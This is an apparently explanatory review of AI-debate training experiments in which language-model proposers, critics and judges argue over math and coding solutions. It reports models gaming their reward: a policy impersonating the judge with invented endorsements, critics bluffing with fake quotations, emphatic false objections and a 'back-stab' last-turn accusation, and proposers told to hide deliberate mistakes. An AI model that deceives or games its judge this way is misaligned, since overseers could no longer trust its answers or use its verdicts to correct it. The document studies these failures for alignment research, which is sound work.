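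Some of the objections were what the inventors of debate had hoped for. In one problem, two sums had a total of 8 and the task was to find their smallest possible product. The proposer calculated a lower limit of about 3.62 for one sum and used that value in its answer. The critic, limited to 100 words, correctly identified the flaw in this answer. The sum can never reach that limit, because a cubic equation that needs three positive roots would then have only one real root. In another debate, the proposer had solved a logarithm problem correctly, but the critic claimed that it had mishandled the case where a term is zero. The judge reworked the algebra and rejected the objection.

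If both players improve together, the win rate can stay steady even while they learn a lot. To check for this, Kenton and colleagues matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later points in the same run. Later proposers did better against a given critic until about 40 percent of the way through training, while critics improved only for about the first 25 percent. They saw no clear cycles in which each player kept relearning how to beat the other's latest strategy.

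They also noticed that learning to please a judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. Under RLVR, the reward was much higher on training problems than on validation problems. With a language-model judge, the gap was much smaller. When trained on only a fifth of the problems, RLVR overfit badly, but the single-player policy still learned to hack the judge. This is probably because an imaginary endorsement works on any problem, while a counting technique works on only a few. Kenton and colleagues warn that a small number of exploitable prompts might therefore be enough to teach a policy to hack its judge everywhere. A critic could learn to hack the judge in the same way, since an emphatic false objection also fits almost any solution.

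### A weaker judge and a right of reply

The standard judge could solve two thirds of the problems on its own, so it did not depend on the critic very much. To make it more dependent, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. They also added a third turn, in which the proposer answers the critic. In the notation used earlier, with b for the proposer's rebuttal, training now pushes toward

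the answer a that maximizes min over c of max over b of J(a, c, b).

A rebuttal can lead the judge to reject a false critique of a correct answer, but also a true critique of a wrong one. Rebuttals improve training only if they restore the scores of correct answers more than those of wrong ones.

Adding a rebuttal apparently helped the weakened judge. Its MCC fell least with a rebuttal, more with only a critique, and most with no critic. Validation accuracy was likewise highest with a rebuttal and lowest with no critic. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge nearly matched the standard judge's accuracy with only a critique. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but fell at a similar rate, so Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast a judge declines may matter more than its starting level. In preliminary tests with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal made no difference.

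The debates themselves were less reassuring. When the proposer couldn't reply, the critic relied mostly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, using bold type and capitals for emphasis, and the judge was easily swayed. Its valid objections were mostly about copying errors. The critic therefore exploited the weakened judge even within the word limit. When the proposer could reply, it also used capitals and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. In one such debate, the critic told the judge to look carefully at a derivative without saying what was wrong with it. The proposer confirmed the derivative in a few sentences and correctly won.

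### Whether slower training explains the result

Kenton and colleagues reduced the learning rate in debate by a factor of four because training two players at once was otherwise unstable. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. A debate run therefore applied less optimization than a single-player run of the same length, and a policy that training has changed less is less likely to exploit the judge.

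The debate runs may have been optimized much less than the single-player runs. Adding up the learning rates over all steps gives a crude measure of optimization. By that measure, a whole debate run equals the first 25 percent of an equally long single-player run. Only half of each debate batch trained the proposer, which could lower that figure to about 12 percent. Thirty percent of the way through training, the single-player policy was impersonating the critic or judge in about 90 percent of its outputs. If the crude measure is right, no debate run was optimized as much as the single-player run had been by that point.

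Slower training does not easily explain all of the results, though. Accuracy in debate climbed for the first 40 percent of the run to a higher peak than the single-player policy's, then held level for the rest. The single-player policy's accuracy declined soon after its peak. If the critic had only slowed the policy down, accuracy in debate should have reached the same peak later and then fallen too. However, a lower learning rate can raise the peak as well as delay it, so the higher peak does not settle the question.

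The experiments with the weakened judge help a little, because they show that slow training alone does not protect every judge. Debate with only a critique protected the weakened judge much less than the standard one, presumably at the same reduced learning rate. The comparison between two and three turns has a milder form of the same problem. With a rebuttal, only a third of each batch trains the solution, so slower optimization could also explain some of the rebuttal's advantage.

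Kenton and colleagues report no single-player run with the same low learning rate and half the batch. They could also have plotted judge MCC against KL divergence from the starting policy, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold scores, to compare policies that had moved equally far. That comparison would have been imperfect, since training the critic also moves the shared weights. The missing baseline matters in practice because debate needs more steps to reach its best accuracy and is harder to run, while lowering the learning rate requires no second player. The experiment supports the claim that this debate recipe outlasted this single-player recipe, but without the matched run we can't tell how much the critic contributed.

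### Instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the reward could overcome prompts to deceive the judge. They told the proposer to give a wrong final answer with a subtle, well-hidden mistake, and the critic to defend wrong answers and attack correct ones. The proposer followed its instruction at first, sometimes clumsily, as when one output included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later in training it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems, and its peak accuracy came close to that of runs with ordinary prompts.

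This happened with and without a critic. Against the weakened judge, the single-player policy spent about the first 20 percent of training learning to ignore its prompt, then began to hack the judge. The judge was harder to hack when there was a critic. Even when both players were told to mislead the weakened judge, the policy reached about the usual peak accuracy for debate, although the judge's verdicts were worse.

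The result depends on the reward working against the instruction to mislead. A proposer gains nothing by being wrong on purpose if an honest solution wins more votes. The critic's reward discouraged only half of its instruction. A critic loses reward if it defends a wrong answer, because that helps the proposer, but it may win by inventing an error in a correct answer. Against the weakened judge, the misleading critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training. Kenton and colleagues call the exercise a relatively mild test and leave models that have learned to deceive, instead of being told to, for future work.

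### Changes that did not help

Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions did not improve on the single-player baseline. In a preliminary experiment, the policy hacked this judge faster than one that saw a single solution. A correct solution could have exposed the faults of a wrong one, but the judge chose partly for reasons other than correctness, and pairwise choice trained the policy more efficiently toward those preferences.

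Asking the proposer to divide its solution into short numbered steps also failed. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. This was the closest the study came to breaking an argument into subclaims, but no opponent chose a step to dispute and the judge still had to assess the whole solution, so it lacked the feature that is supposed to make subclaims useful. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. The result is evidence against tidy formatting as a defence, but it provides little evidence about debates in which an opponent can challenge each subclaim separately.

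Debates that allowed a draw, and debates against a frozen critic, did no better than the single-player baseline and sometimes did worse. These runs were preliminary, and the paper gives no curves for them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate by selecting among sampled answers instead of training a model, found that an untrained critic provided most of the benefit. A frozen critic may be enough against a policy that only selects from its existing outputs, but fail against one that can learn to get past it over many training steps.

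### Critics that know the truth

Because the critic stopped improving so early, Kenton and colleagues tested whether it had reached the limit of its ability. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time with the answer key. One version of the critic just classified each solution as correct or incorrect. It learned to do this with reasonable accuracy on new problems, so the model could recognize many wrong answers.

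Another version earned reward when the frozen judge reached the right verdict, so it had to persuade the judge to reject wrong answers and accept correct ones. Its reward rose only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too hard to move from its initial judgment. They did not examine the transcripts to find out which.

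The two rewards are not directly comparable, since one depends on the critic's own verdict and the other on someone else's. Even so, the results suggest that much of the difficulty was in getting the judge to see that an answer was wrong, even when the critic recognized it. In ordinary debate, the critic has an easier way to earn reward, because it never has to defend a correct answer and can use whatever objection the judge finds persuasive.

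### Verdicts on the final answer

In every version of the experiment, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, regardless of the reasoning. This made the results easy to check against the answer key, but it also meant that a critic could win without identifying the wrong step, either by proposing a different answer or by making the judge doubt the original one. A critic could also find a real flaw and still deserve to lose, because a solution with a wrong step can reach the right answer.

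Once the judge saw an error in the proposer's reasoning, it could therefore no longer trust the answer, and it might have to solve the problem itself to decide whether the answer was right anyway. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that solving the problem is much harder than checking one faulty step, and that having to do so removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

One transcript from the experiments on misleading proposers shows the problem. The task was to find the smallest whole number n such that n and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root all differ after rounding down. The proposer's analysis found no solution, but it gave the answer 1024 without explanation. The gap in the argument was obvious, but the judge still had to test 1024. It miscalculated the eighth root, then asserted that 1024 was the known correct answer. When it recalculated, it found that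 the seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2. It reached the right verdict mainly because it could do the arithmetic.

The experiment gives little information about obfuscated arguments because the solutions were short, the problems had definite answers, and the judge could often work out the answer alone. Accuracy on final answers also does not show whether the policy learned to reason soundly, a weakness that RLVR shares. Kenton and colleagues expect that persuasive but false arguments could be much harder for a judge to recognize on tasks without an objective answer.

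### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. Their judge tended to favour longer text, and going second gave the critic a further advantage. The proposer has to write a solution that survives any objection, while the critic can read that solution and tailor one objection to it. The critic also speaks last in a two-turn debate.

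A critic that always wins destroys the proposer's training signal. The proposer learns mathematics from the difference between the reward for correct answers and the reward for wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. A correct answer then earns 0.5 more on average. If a dominant critic reduces these rates to 4 and 2 percent, the difference is only 0.02, while chance variation among eight votes has a standard deviation of about 0.07 for a correct answer. Training can still reinforce whatever occasionally wins a vote, but that may have very little to do with being right. (The numbers are invented, and the paper does not trace the collapse step by step.)

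Instructions did not prevent this kind of hacking. The judge's prompt told it to ignore persuasive language and to remember that the critic had to look for flaws even in a correct solution. The Honest Broker prompt warned the critic against misleading the judge. Limiting the length of the visible critique, but not the critic's private reasoning, worked better. Accuracy held with limits of up to 150 words because the game stayed balanced enough, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

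Even the limited critiques contained what Kenton and colleagues call silly attempts at persuasion, such as demands that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the strongest case regardless of guilt, and accept that it may lie as long as the proposer's solutions are correct and well-behaved. But they also regard these tactics as judge hacking and say that having to restrain the critic does not inspire confidence.

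How much the word limit weakens the critic depends on the flaw. In the problem about two sums, one sentence was enough to say that a value could not occur. A mistake that depends on several interacting assumptions may take a page to explain, and a critic with 100 words can then only assert that it exists. The judge would have trouble telling this true objection from a bluff. The proposer, whose solution has no length limit, could in principle learn to favour mistakes that take more than 100 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues recognize that a limited critic may fail to expose subtle errors, but they did not measure how often this happened.

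Subclaims are meant to make short critiques sufficient. In the prime-counting game of Irving and colleagues, for example, the critic only has to name one half in each turn. The DeepMind experiment had no such exchange, so the critic had to make its whole case in one turn. A longer debate about progressively smaller claims might allow a tight word limit without losing difficult objections, if the critic can tell which claim to dispute.

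Finding a workable limit also took some trial and error, and Kenton and colleagues could check accuracy against an answer key as they went. Without an answer key, a developer would still notice a critic that won every time, but could easily miss one that won 60 percent of the time by arguing that correct answers were wrong. Kenton and colleagues note that in another group's training experiments, which used different models and easier problems, the critic's false objections became more of a problem even as the proposer's accuracy improved.

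## A critic that learned to condemn correct answers

In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a critic without DeepMind's tight word limit. The proposer's answers improved, but the judge became much worse at assessing them, mainly because the critic persuaded it to reject correct answers.

### Setup and results

The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and older model from Meta. In a second set of runs, the Qwen model was also the judge. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a widely used collection of competition problems.

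In the two-turn debate, the proposer gives a solution and the critic objects. The four-turn debate adds a rebuttal from the proposer and a final statement from the critic, so the critic speaks last in both. Each debater also reasons in private before its first turn. Each turn and each piece of private reasoning had a limit of 768 tokens, very roughly 550 words. Wells and colleagues compared these debates with RLVR and with a proposer trained against the judge alone.

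They used a single solution per debate because when both debaters answered, they often gave essentially the same solution, then agreed with each other or argued about irrelevant details. Assigning one debater to object guarantees a disagreement, but when the solution is correct, the critic has no true argument that would win.

Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 problems. The training program compared each proposer's reward with the average for the eight proposers on the same problem, and did the same separately for the critics. Wells and colleagues estimated the cost of a four-turn run at $2.50 per step, or $250 for 100 steps.

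Accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate protocols did better than the proposer-only baseline but worse than RLVR. With the Qwen judge, all four kinds of training gave similar results because that judge could tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start.

The baseline's accuracy also rose, so the experiment cannot show whether debate prevents the decline seen in DeepMind's single-player policy. At most, it shows that debate improved the proposer more than the baseline training did. Even that is tentative, because the published curves come from one random seed, although Wells and colleagues say their other runs were consistent with it. They also put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline's, and acknowledge that they were to some extent aiming for a positive result.

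### What the critic learned

Wells and colleagues tracked how often the judge's verdict agreed with the truth. In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, agreement dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeatedly calling it incomplete or saying it fell short of a proper proof. In the four-turn debates, the critic also learned what Wells and colleagues call a "back-stab". It said in its first critique that the solution appeared correct, then declared it wrong in its last turn. The early agreement gave the proposer nothing to rebut, and the proposer had no turns left after the accusation.

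Here the critic hacked the judge, even though the debaters' prompts included a note about seeking the truth. Wells and colleagues think that prompts mostly determine where training starts, while the order of turns and the reward rule determine where it goes. DeepMind's results fit this view, since critics with the "Honest Broker" prompt ended up behaving just like critics prompted to attack.

Some of the rejections may have been more reasonable than they look. Wells and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, while the judge assessed whether the proposal was valid. A solution limited to 768 tokens may well skip steps, and a judge that rejects it as an incomplete proof has not necessarily been fooled. Wells and colleagues read the transcripts and consider the critiques spurious, but they also suspect that the judge's instructions, which offered three possible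 verdicts, could be part of the problem.

### How the proposer could still improve

It seems odd that a proposer could learn from a judge that rejects most correct answers. But its training depends on how much more reward correct answers earn than wrong ones, however low the average. Call this difference the *acceptance gap*:

g = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted).

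Suppose the judge accepts 10 percent of correct answers and 2 percent of wrong ones. Then g = 0.08, and a correct answer still earns more on average than a wrong one. There is no signal when the two rates are equal, whether both are zero or both are 50 percent. If the judge accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, training makes the proposer worse.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived this result for GRPO, the training algorithm that also divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation σ. The average advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one is then g/σ. In their model, errors that leave g positive slow learning but don't change where it ends. They tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs while adding random errors to its rewards. Accuracy rose when g was positive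 and fell when g was negative.

The table below applies this to a judge whose proposer is right 90 percent of the time. The acceptance rates are invented, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Hypothetical judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap g | Agreement with truth | Judge MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the critic learns to hack | 80% | 30% | 0.50 | 79% | 0.35 |
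| Hacked, proposer still improves | 10% | 2% | 0.08 | 19% | 0.08 |
| Hacked, proposer gets worse | 10% | 12% | −0.02 | 18% | −0.02 |

The two hacked judges agree with the truth almost equally often, yet they push the proposer in opposite directions. Agreement barely reflects this difference because most answers are correct. Judge MCC does reflect it, because its numerator is g times the number of correct answers times the number of wrong answers, so MCC always has the same sign as g. The rise in accuracy that Wells and colleagues saw suggests that their hacked judge was more like the one in the middle row.

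The proposer learns slowly from such a judge. Wells and colleagues subtracted the group average but did not divide by σ, so in this example the proposer's signal would shrink to about a sixth of its original size. If each verdict were yes or no, the judge would reject all eight solutions in about 46 percent of groups, and the proposer would learn nothing from those groups.

An average gap can also hide a kind of wrong answer that the judge often accepts. Suppose that one wrong answer in 20 is of a kind that the judge accepts 30 percent of the time, and that it accepts the rest only 0.5 percent of the time. The average for wrong answers is still about 2 percent, but the exceptional kind earns three times as much reward as a correct answer, so training will favour it. Random errors like those that Rad and colleagues added don't single out one kind of answer. Wrong answers whose flaws the critic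 can't locate could become the exceptional kind if the judge had learned to discount the critic's routine condemnations and respond only to specific objections.

### Whether the critic has to be honest

Kenton and colleagues accept a one-sided critic because developers would deploy only the proposer's first answer. They suggest that the critic's advantage could be seen as debate working as intended, because it forces the proposer to write an overwhelmingly convincing solution. In their experiment with misleading prompts, the proposer still improved about as much as usual against a critic that kept inventing errors, which offers some support for this view.

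Wells and colleagues accept much of this argument. They also expect developers to use the proposer's answer without a debate, and say a dishonest critic may be acceptable if the answers get better. Still, they think the hacking may be their most important observation.

The main worry is that nothing in the critic's reward keeps the acceptance gap open. The critic gains from every rejection, so it gains most from attacking whichever kind of answer is more common. In the hypothetical case above, reducing the acceptance of correct answers from 80 to 10 percent adds 0.63 to the critic's average reward, while reducing the acceptance of wrong answers from 30 to 2 percent adds only 0.028. A critic facing a good proposer therefore gets most of its training in attacking correct answers. If it finds an objection that works equally well against every answer, the gap closes and the judge no longer rewards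 correct answers more than wrong ones. The collapse in DeepMind's preliminary runs without a word limit may be an example.

Without an answer key, a developer could not tell from the proposer's falling win rate whether its answers were getting better or worse.

Dishonesty could also spread from the critic to the proposer. In DeepMind's runs, the two roles share one set of weights, so discarding the critic's text at deployment does not undo what the weights learned from producing it. This is a serious concern because Kenton and colleagues' main hope for debate is that more accurate rewards will stop models from learning a general tendency to cheat, which they fear could grow out of many small cheats rewarded in training. A critic that wins by inventing errors is being rewarded for this kind of cheating. Separate weights for the two roles would reduce the risk but, as Kenton and colleagues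 point out, would double the memory needed. Neither group measured whether debate training made its model less honest in other situations.

The critic's honesty matters more directly if developers also run debates after deployment. Kenton and colleagues suggest doing this occasionally to catch bad behaviour in a model that has already had debate training. Developers would then rely on the judge's verdict itself, and a judge that rejects 90 percent of good work would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

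### Why DeepMind's judge held up better

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard levels of MATH | Similar to a harder competition |
| Private reasoning | Up to 768 tokens | Any length |
| Critic's visible response | Up to 768 tokens per turn | 50 to 150 words |
| Accuracy without a critic | Kept rising | Peaked, then fell |
| Judge's accuracy with a critic | Fell, mainly on correct answers | Held steady for much longer |

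Kenton and colleagues blame the difference largely on the choice of problems. They argue that the Qwen model had mostly mastered both solving MATH problems and judging solutions before training began, which led Wells and colleagues to handicap it with a short limit on reasoning. DeepMind's policy initially got about a third of its answers wrong, so its critic had many real errors to find. Kenton and colleagues also mention using more capable models and updating all of the policy's weights.

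If they are right, the rise in accuracy that Wells and colleagues found may be less impressive than it sounds. A model that can already solve a problem but keeps running out of room can improve by learning to write more concisely. That probably takes a much weaker signal than learning new mathematics, which would help explain why the proposer kept improving under such a bad judge. It would also account for the baseline's steady improvement.

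The word limit is at least as plausible a cause of the judge's decline. In the four-turn debates, the critic could write about 1,100 words, more than seven times DeepMind's highest limit. DeepMind's critic also hacked the judge when it had no word limit, on harder problems and with unrestricted reasoning, so an easy dataset can't be the only cause. But accuracy collapsed at DeepMind and rose for Wells and colleagues, and neither group varied the problems, the reasoning limit and the critic's word limit one at a time. The judges also differed. A fair test would give the Qwen critic a 100-word limit and keep everything else the same.

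### The last word

Wells and colleagues blame the critic's behaviour on their game, which gave the critic no reward for honesty and the advantage of moving last.

Evidence from other kinds of debate suggests that speaking last does not help with every judge. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5, a very old model, favoured the side that spoke last. The human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) favoured the side that spoke first, choosing the correct side 63 percent of the time when it spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. In debates without a deliberately introduced bias, the figures were 75 and 32 percent.

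The order in which two parties appear can affect a judge's decision even when the judge has no overall preference for the first or second. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), language models decided legal disputes, and reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11 to 58 percent of trials, depending on the model. GPT-5.1 chose the first party almost exactly half the time, but reversing the order still changed its decision in 17 percent of trials.

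These studies examine the order in which a judge hears two sides. They don't address the critic's further advantage of being able to adapt its attack to a finished solution. A rebuttal turn lets the proposer answer that attack, and this seemed to help DeepMind's weakened judge. DeepMind also instructed that judge to ignore who spoke last.

Wells and colleagues suggest having both debaters write their final statements simultaneously, so that neither can tailor its statement to the other's. A developer could also vary the order in which the judge reads them. However, a critic could still back-stab the proposer by praising the solution at first and saving its accusation for the final statement, where the proposer can't reply. To prevent that, the rules could forbid new objections in the final turn, or the judge could hold the critic to its earlier statement that the solution was correct. Cross-examination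 similarly holds the proposer to its earlier statements.

### Making false critiques costly

Their other suggestion is to penalize the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. The difficulty is deciding when the proposer has shown this. If the same judge decides, the proposer has a reason to call every critique spurious, including the true ones, and a judge that was swayed by the critic's harsh language may also be swayed by the proposer's.

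DeepSeek met a similar problem when training a model to grade mathematical proofs (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025). The grader earned full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the flaws it described did not exist. DeepSeek trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score, and added its verdict to the grader's reward. This check is close to the penalty Wells and colleagues have in mind, but the grader's scores still had to match those of human experts. Debate is meant for tasks where such scores are unavailable or unreliable.

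A developer could also pay the critic a fixed amount c for conceding. Assume that the critic knows whether the solution is correct. It will concede to correct solutions and attack wrong ones only if

(share of correct answers rejected) < c < (share of wrong answers rejected).

The distance between these limits is the acceptance gap g. With the first judge in the hypothetical table, any reward for honesty between 0.20 and 0.70 would work. With the second, the reward would have to fall between 0.90 and 0.98, and a developer without an answer key could not find that range. Rewarding honesty therefore works best before the critic has learned to hack the judge, and may fail afterward. The reward would be even harder to choose if the critic were unsure whether a solution is right.

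Improving the judge would help both the proposer and the critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped only if the judge treated the critic's position as a claim to verify rather than testimony to summarize. Wells and colleagues assume that developers would fine-tune the judge to match human verdicts on a small set of debates, which could include harsh attacks on correct solutions. But they worry that fixing one failure after another may only reveal subtler ones.

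The simplest way to keep a critic from learning false objections is not to train it. An untrained critic can still make them, but it won't make them more often just because they work. Wells and colleagues had not yet tested such a static critic, though they knew of early results from Arcadia Alignment suggesting that one might do better.

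## Selecting the best of many answers against an untrained critic

An untrained critic cannot adapt when the proposer finds answers it fails to criticize. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment tested whether debate's benefit comes from having a critic or from optimizing it. They sampled many solutions and critiques without training the models, then calculated which ones players of different strengths would choose.

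### The game tree

For each question, the proposer wrote 50 solutions and the critic wrote 50 critiques of each. In a longer version of the game, the proposer also wrote 20 rebuttals to every critique, which makes 50,000 debates per question. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, played both roles in the main experiments. The judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open-weight model, which answered only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the solution was correct. Its score for a debate was the probability it gave to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Generating the debates cost about $500 per question, and judging them cost about $3.

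Here best-of-n draws its n items from such a pool, with replacement. If the N items have ranks from 1 (lowest) to N (highest), the chance of keeping the item with rank r is

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

This is the chance that every draw ranks r or lower, minus the chance that every draw ranks below r. With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top solution wins with probability 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent, and one of the top ten wins about 89 percent of the time. With n = 20, the top solution's chance rises to 33 percent. Because the formula works for any n, the researchers could vary each player's strength without sampling again.

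They worked backwards from the end of the debate. For each solution, they ranked the critiques by how far each lowered the judge's score, then applied the formula with strength m, which favours the most damaging critiques. The solution's value is its average score under those weights. They then ranked the solutions by value and applied the formula again with strength n. The proposer's accuracy is the total probability of the correct solutions. As n and m grow, the probability concentrates on the solution that maximizes the minimum over c of J(a, c), as in the idealized debate game. When m = 1, all 50 critiques count equally, so the critic is not optimized.

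An invented example shows how optimizing the critic can change which solution wins. Suppose a wrong solution scores 0.60 after 45 of its critiques and zero after the other five, which contain a working counterexample. A correct solution scores 0.50 after every critique. With an unoptimized critic, the wrong solution wins with an average score of 0.54 to 0.50. A best-of-10 critic draws at least one of the five counterexamples 65 percent of the time. This lowers the wrong solution's average to 0.21, so the correct one wins. But if five critiques of the correct solution contain a fake counterexample that the judge believes, its average falls to 0.17 and the wrong solution wins again.

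### Results by domain

Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions from three sources. LiveCodeBench is a set of competitive programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles that require inferring a rule for transforming coloured grids, and miniF2F-Lean consists of statements to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The judge had to predict whether a program would pass hidden tests, a grid was exactly right, or a proof would pass Lean's checker. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet got right more than 5 percent but no more than 60 percent of the time.

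| Domain | Proposer selected against judge alone | With an untrained critic | With a rebuttal as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Win rate up, accuracy down | Win rate lower, accuracy higher | Accuracy higher still |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy up about 20 points | Accuracy higher | Accuracy higher still |
| miniF2F-Lean | Signs of judge hacking | Win rate lower, accuracy higher | Win rate up, accuracy down |

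On LiveCodeBench, selection alone reproduced the pattern that Gao and colleagues found in 2022, in which the judge's approval rises as the answers get worse. Adding an untrained critic reversed this pattern. The critic's prompt told it to argue that every solution was wrong and never concede, so it must have made false objections to correct programs too. These objections don't harm best-of-n selection if they lower every solution's score by about the same amount, because only the ranking matters.

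The rebuttal probably hurt on Lean because the judge could not run the proofs. A critic can claim that a cited theorem does not exist in Lean's library, and the proposer can reply that it does. Unless the judge knows the library well, it cannot tell who is right. If the proposer defends bad proofs as confidently as good ones, a rebuttal restores the scores of both. Arcadia Alignment did not test this explanation.

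Optimizing the critic, or the critic and the rebuttal together, made almost no difference to average accuracy in any of the three domains. The same pattern appeared with other debaters and judges, and with 30 questions chosen at random from those Sonnet sometimes got right.

### Extra thinking and extra samples

A critic adds text to each debate, so the gains could have come from extra computation alone. To test this, the researchers generated new solutions with Sonnet's private reasoning, which they had otherwise turned off to save money. They capped this reasoning at the length of the longest critique and rebuttal. Accuracy rose in all three domains, but in two of them selecting against the judge alone still led to overoptimization. Debate did better than the extra reasoning on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 but worse on Lean.

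This control matches the length of one debate, but the procedure runs many debates about each solution. Even an unoptimized critic's score is an average over 50 critiques, and with rebuttals it draws on 1,000 exchanges. Averaging makes scores less noisy, which matters a lot when a proposer picks the solution with the highest score, because the highest of many noisy scores is often high by luck.

A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post compares averaging the judge's score over ordinary critiques and rebuttals with using the same number of extra samples to search for the most damaging ones. Averaging had a large effect, while searching had very little, except on LiveCodeBench when the proposer could reply. Much of the apparent benefit of an opponent may therefore come from asking the judge about a solution many times, with different objections each time.

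The critic's content still matters. The researchers let the Qwen judge reason before answering on LiveCodeBench and sampled its verdict eight times. This made it a more accurate guide when it judged solutions alone, but debate still did better. A critique from Sonnet gave the weaker judge information that more of its own reasoning did not. *When does debate help a weak judge?* similarly found that untrained critics help when they are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

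### What a stronger critique looked like

Although the average on LiveCodeBench stayed flat, optimizing the critic raised accuracy on five of the ten problems and lowered it on at least one. Arcadia Alignment attributes this variation to counterexamples. The surest way to make the judge reject a program was to show an input on which the program fails, but Sonnet could only sometimes work one out without private reasoning.

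One problem was to find the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped tree with N arms of length M. The proposer guessed the formula NM(NM + N − 1) from a single worked example. A weak critique tested the formula on two arms of length one and calculated 6, which matched, so it could only assert that the formula must fail somewhere else. The judge scored the solution at 0.59. A stronger critique calculated 4 for the same case, and the score fell to zero.

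Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample, but the correct answer is 5. The walk takes one step to the end of an arm, one step back to the centre, and an average of three more to reach the other end. The formula is wrong for this case, as the critic claimed, but the critic's arithmetic was wrong too. The judge, limited to one word, either missed the mistake or disregarded it. The same miscalculation might have led it to reject a correct program that gave 5. Selecting the most damaging critique rewards objections that sound like counterexamples, and this one happened to identify a real error.

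On the problem where optimization lowered accuracy, the proposer had to find the cheapest combination of machines. In the strongest critique, the critic questioned a search method that works only if costs fall steadily and then rise. This suspicion was reasonable because rounding breaks that pattern. But the critic miscalculated some of the costs in both of its worked examples, and by its own account the method gave the right result in both. The critic could find a suspicious step but couldn't show that it failed. When no critique contains a true counterexample, selection picks critiques that lower the score for some other reason.

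The critic's lack of private reasoning made this worse. The researchers noticed that it often claimed several flaws, retracted them as mistaken partway through its critique, and only then identified a real one. By that point the judge had good reason to distrust it. A critic that can reason privately first, like DeepMind's, could discard mistaken claims before the judge saw them.

### How much the null result rules out

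On LiveCodeBench without rebuttals, the effect of optimizing the critic ranged from unclear to negative. With rebuttals, it looked mildly helpful once the proposer was strongly optimized, but the 95 percent confidence interval included zero. Arcadia Alignment does not claim that optimizing the critic is useless.

Ten questions are too few to detect a small effect. Suppose the true benefit of an optimized critic varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. This figure is invented, but it is modest given that some questions gained and others lost. The average benefit over ten questions would then have a margin of error of about 10 points. In DeepMind's experiment, the entire gain from debate at peak accuracy was about 2 points, which would be too small to detect here.

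Optimizing the critic also makes the measurement noisier. Best-of-10 puts so much weight on the most damaging critiques that the weighted average of 50 is only about as reliable as a plain average of nine or ten. The critic gets stronger, but the proposer loses most of the averaging that helped it choose an answer. These two effects could cancel, in which case a flat result would hide a real benefit from harsher criticism.

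Another limitation is that the proposer exerted little pressure. The formula log n − (n − 1)/n puts its KL divergence from the original model at about 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 2.0 for n = 20, compared with about 10 in the largest best-of-n test by Gao and colleagues. These figures are upper bounds, because the formula is exact only when scores never tie and the supply of distinct outputs is unlimited. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the formula as a bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares it with exact values in examples where the true divergence levels off. When outputs are selected from a pool of 50, the divergence can never exceed log 50, or about 3.9 nats, however large n becomes.

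The researchers reply that the proposer's win rate rose by more than 20 points, far more than a single step of reinforcement learning would achieve, and that on LiveCodeBench the selection pressure was enough to hack the judge when there was no critic. But the LiveCodeBench result shows only that this pressure could defeat an unaided judge that answered in one word. Testing whether the critic needs to improve requires a proposer strong enough to start defeating the untrained critic. In most of these experiments the proposer was not that strong, although some of the accuracy curves had begun to bend downward, and the researchers suggest that an optimized critic might become useful at that point.

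### DeepMind's frozen critics

Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind found no benefit from frozen critics and concluded that the critic must be trained. Neither their result nor Arcadia's is strong, because DeepMind's runs were preliminary and Arcadia's experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit.

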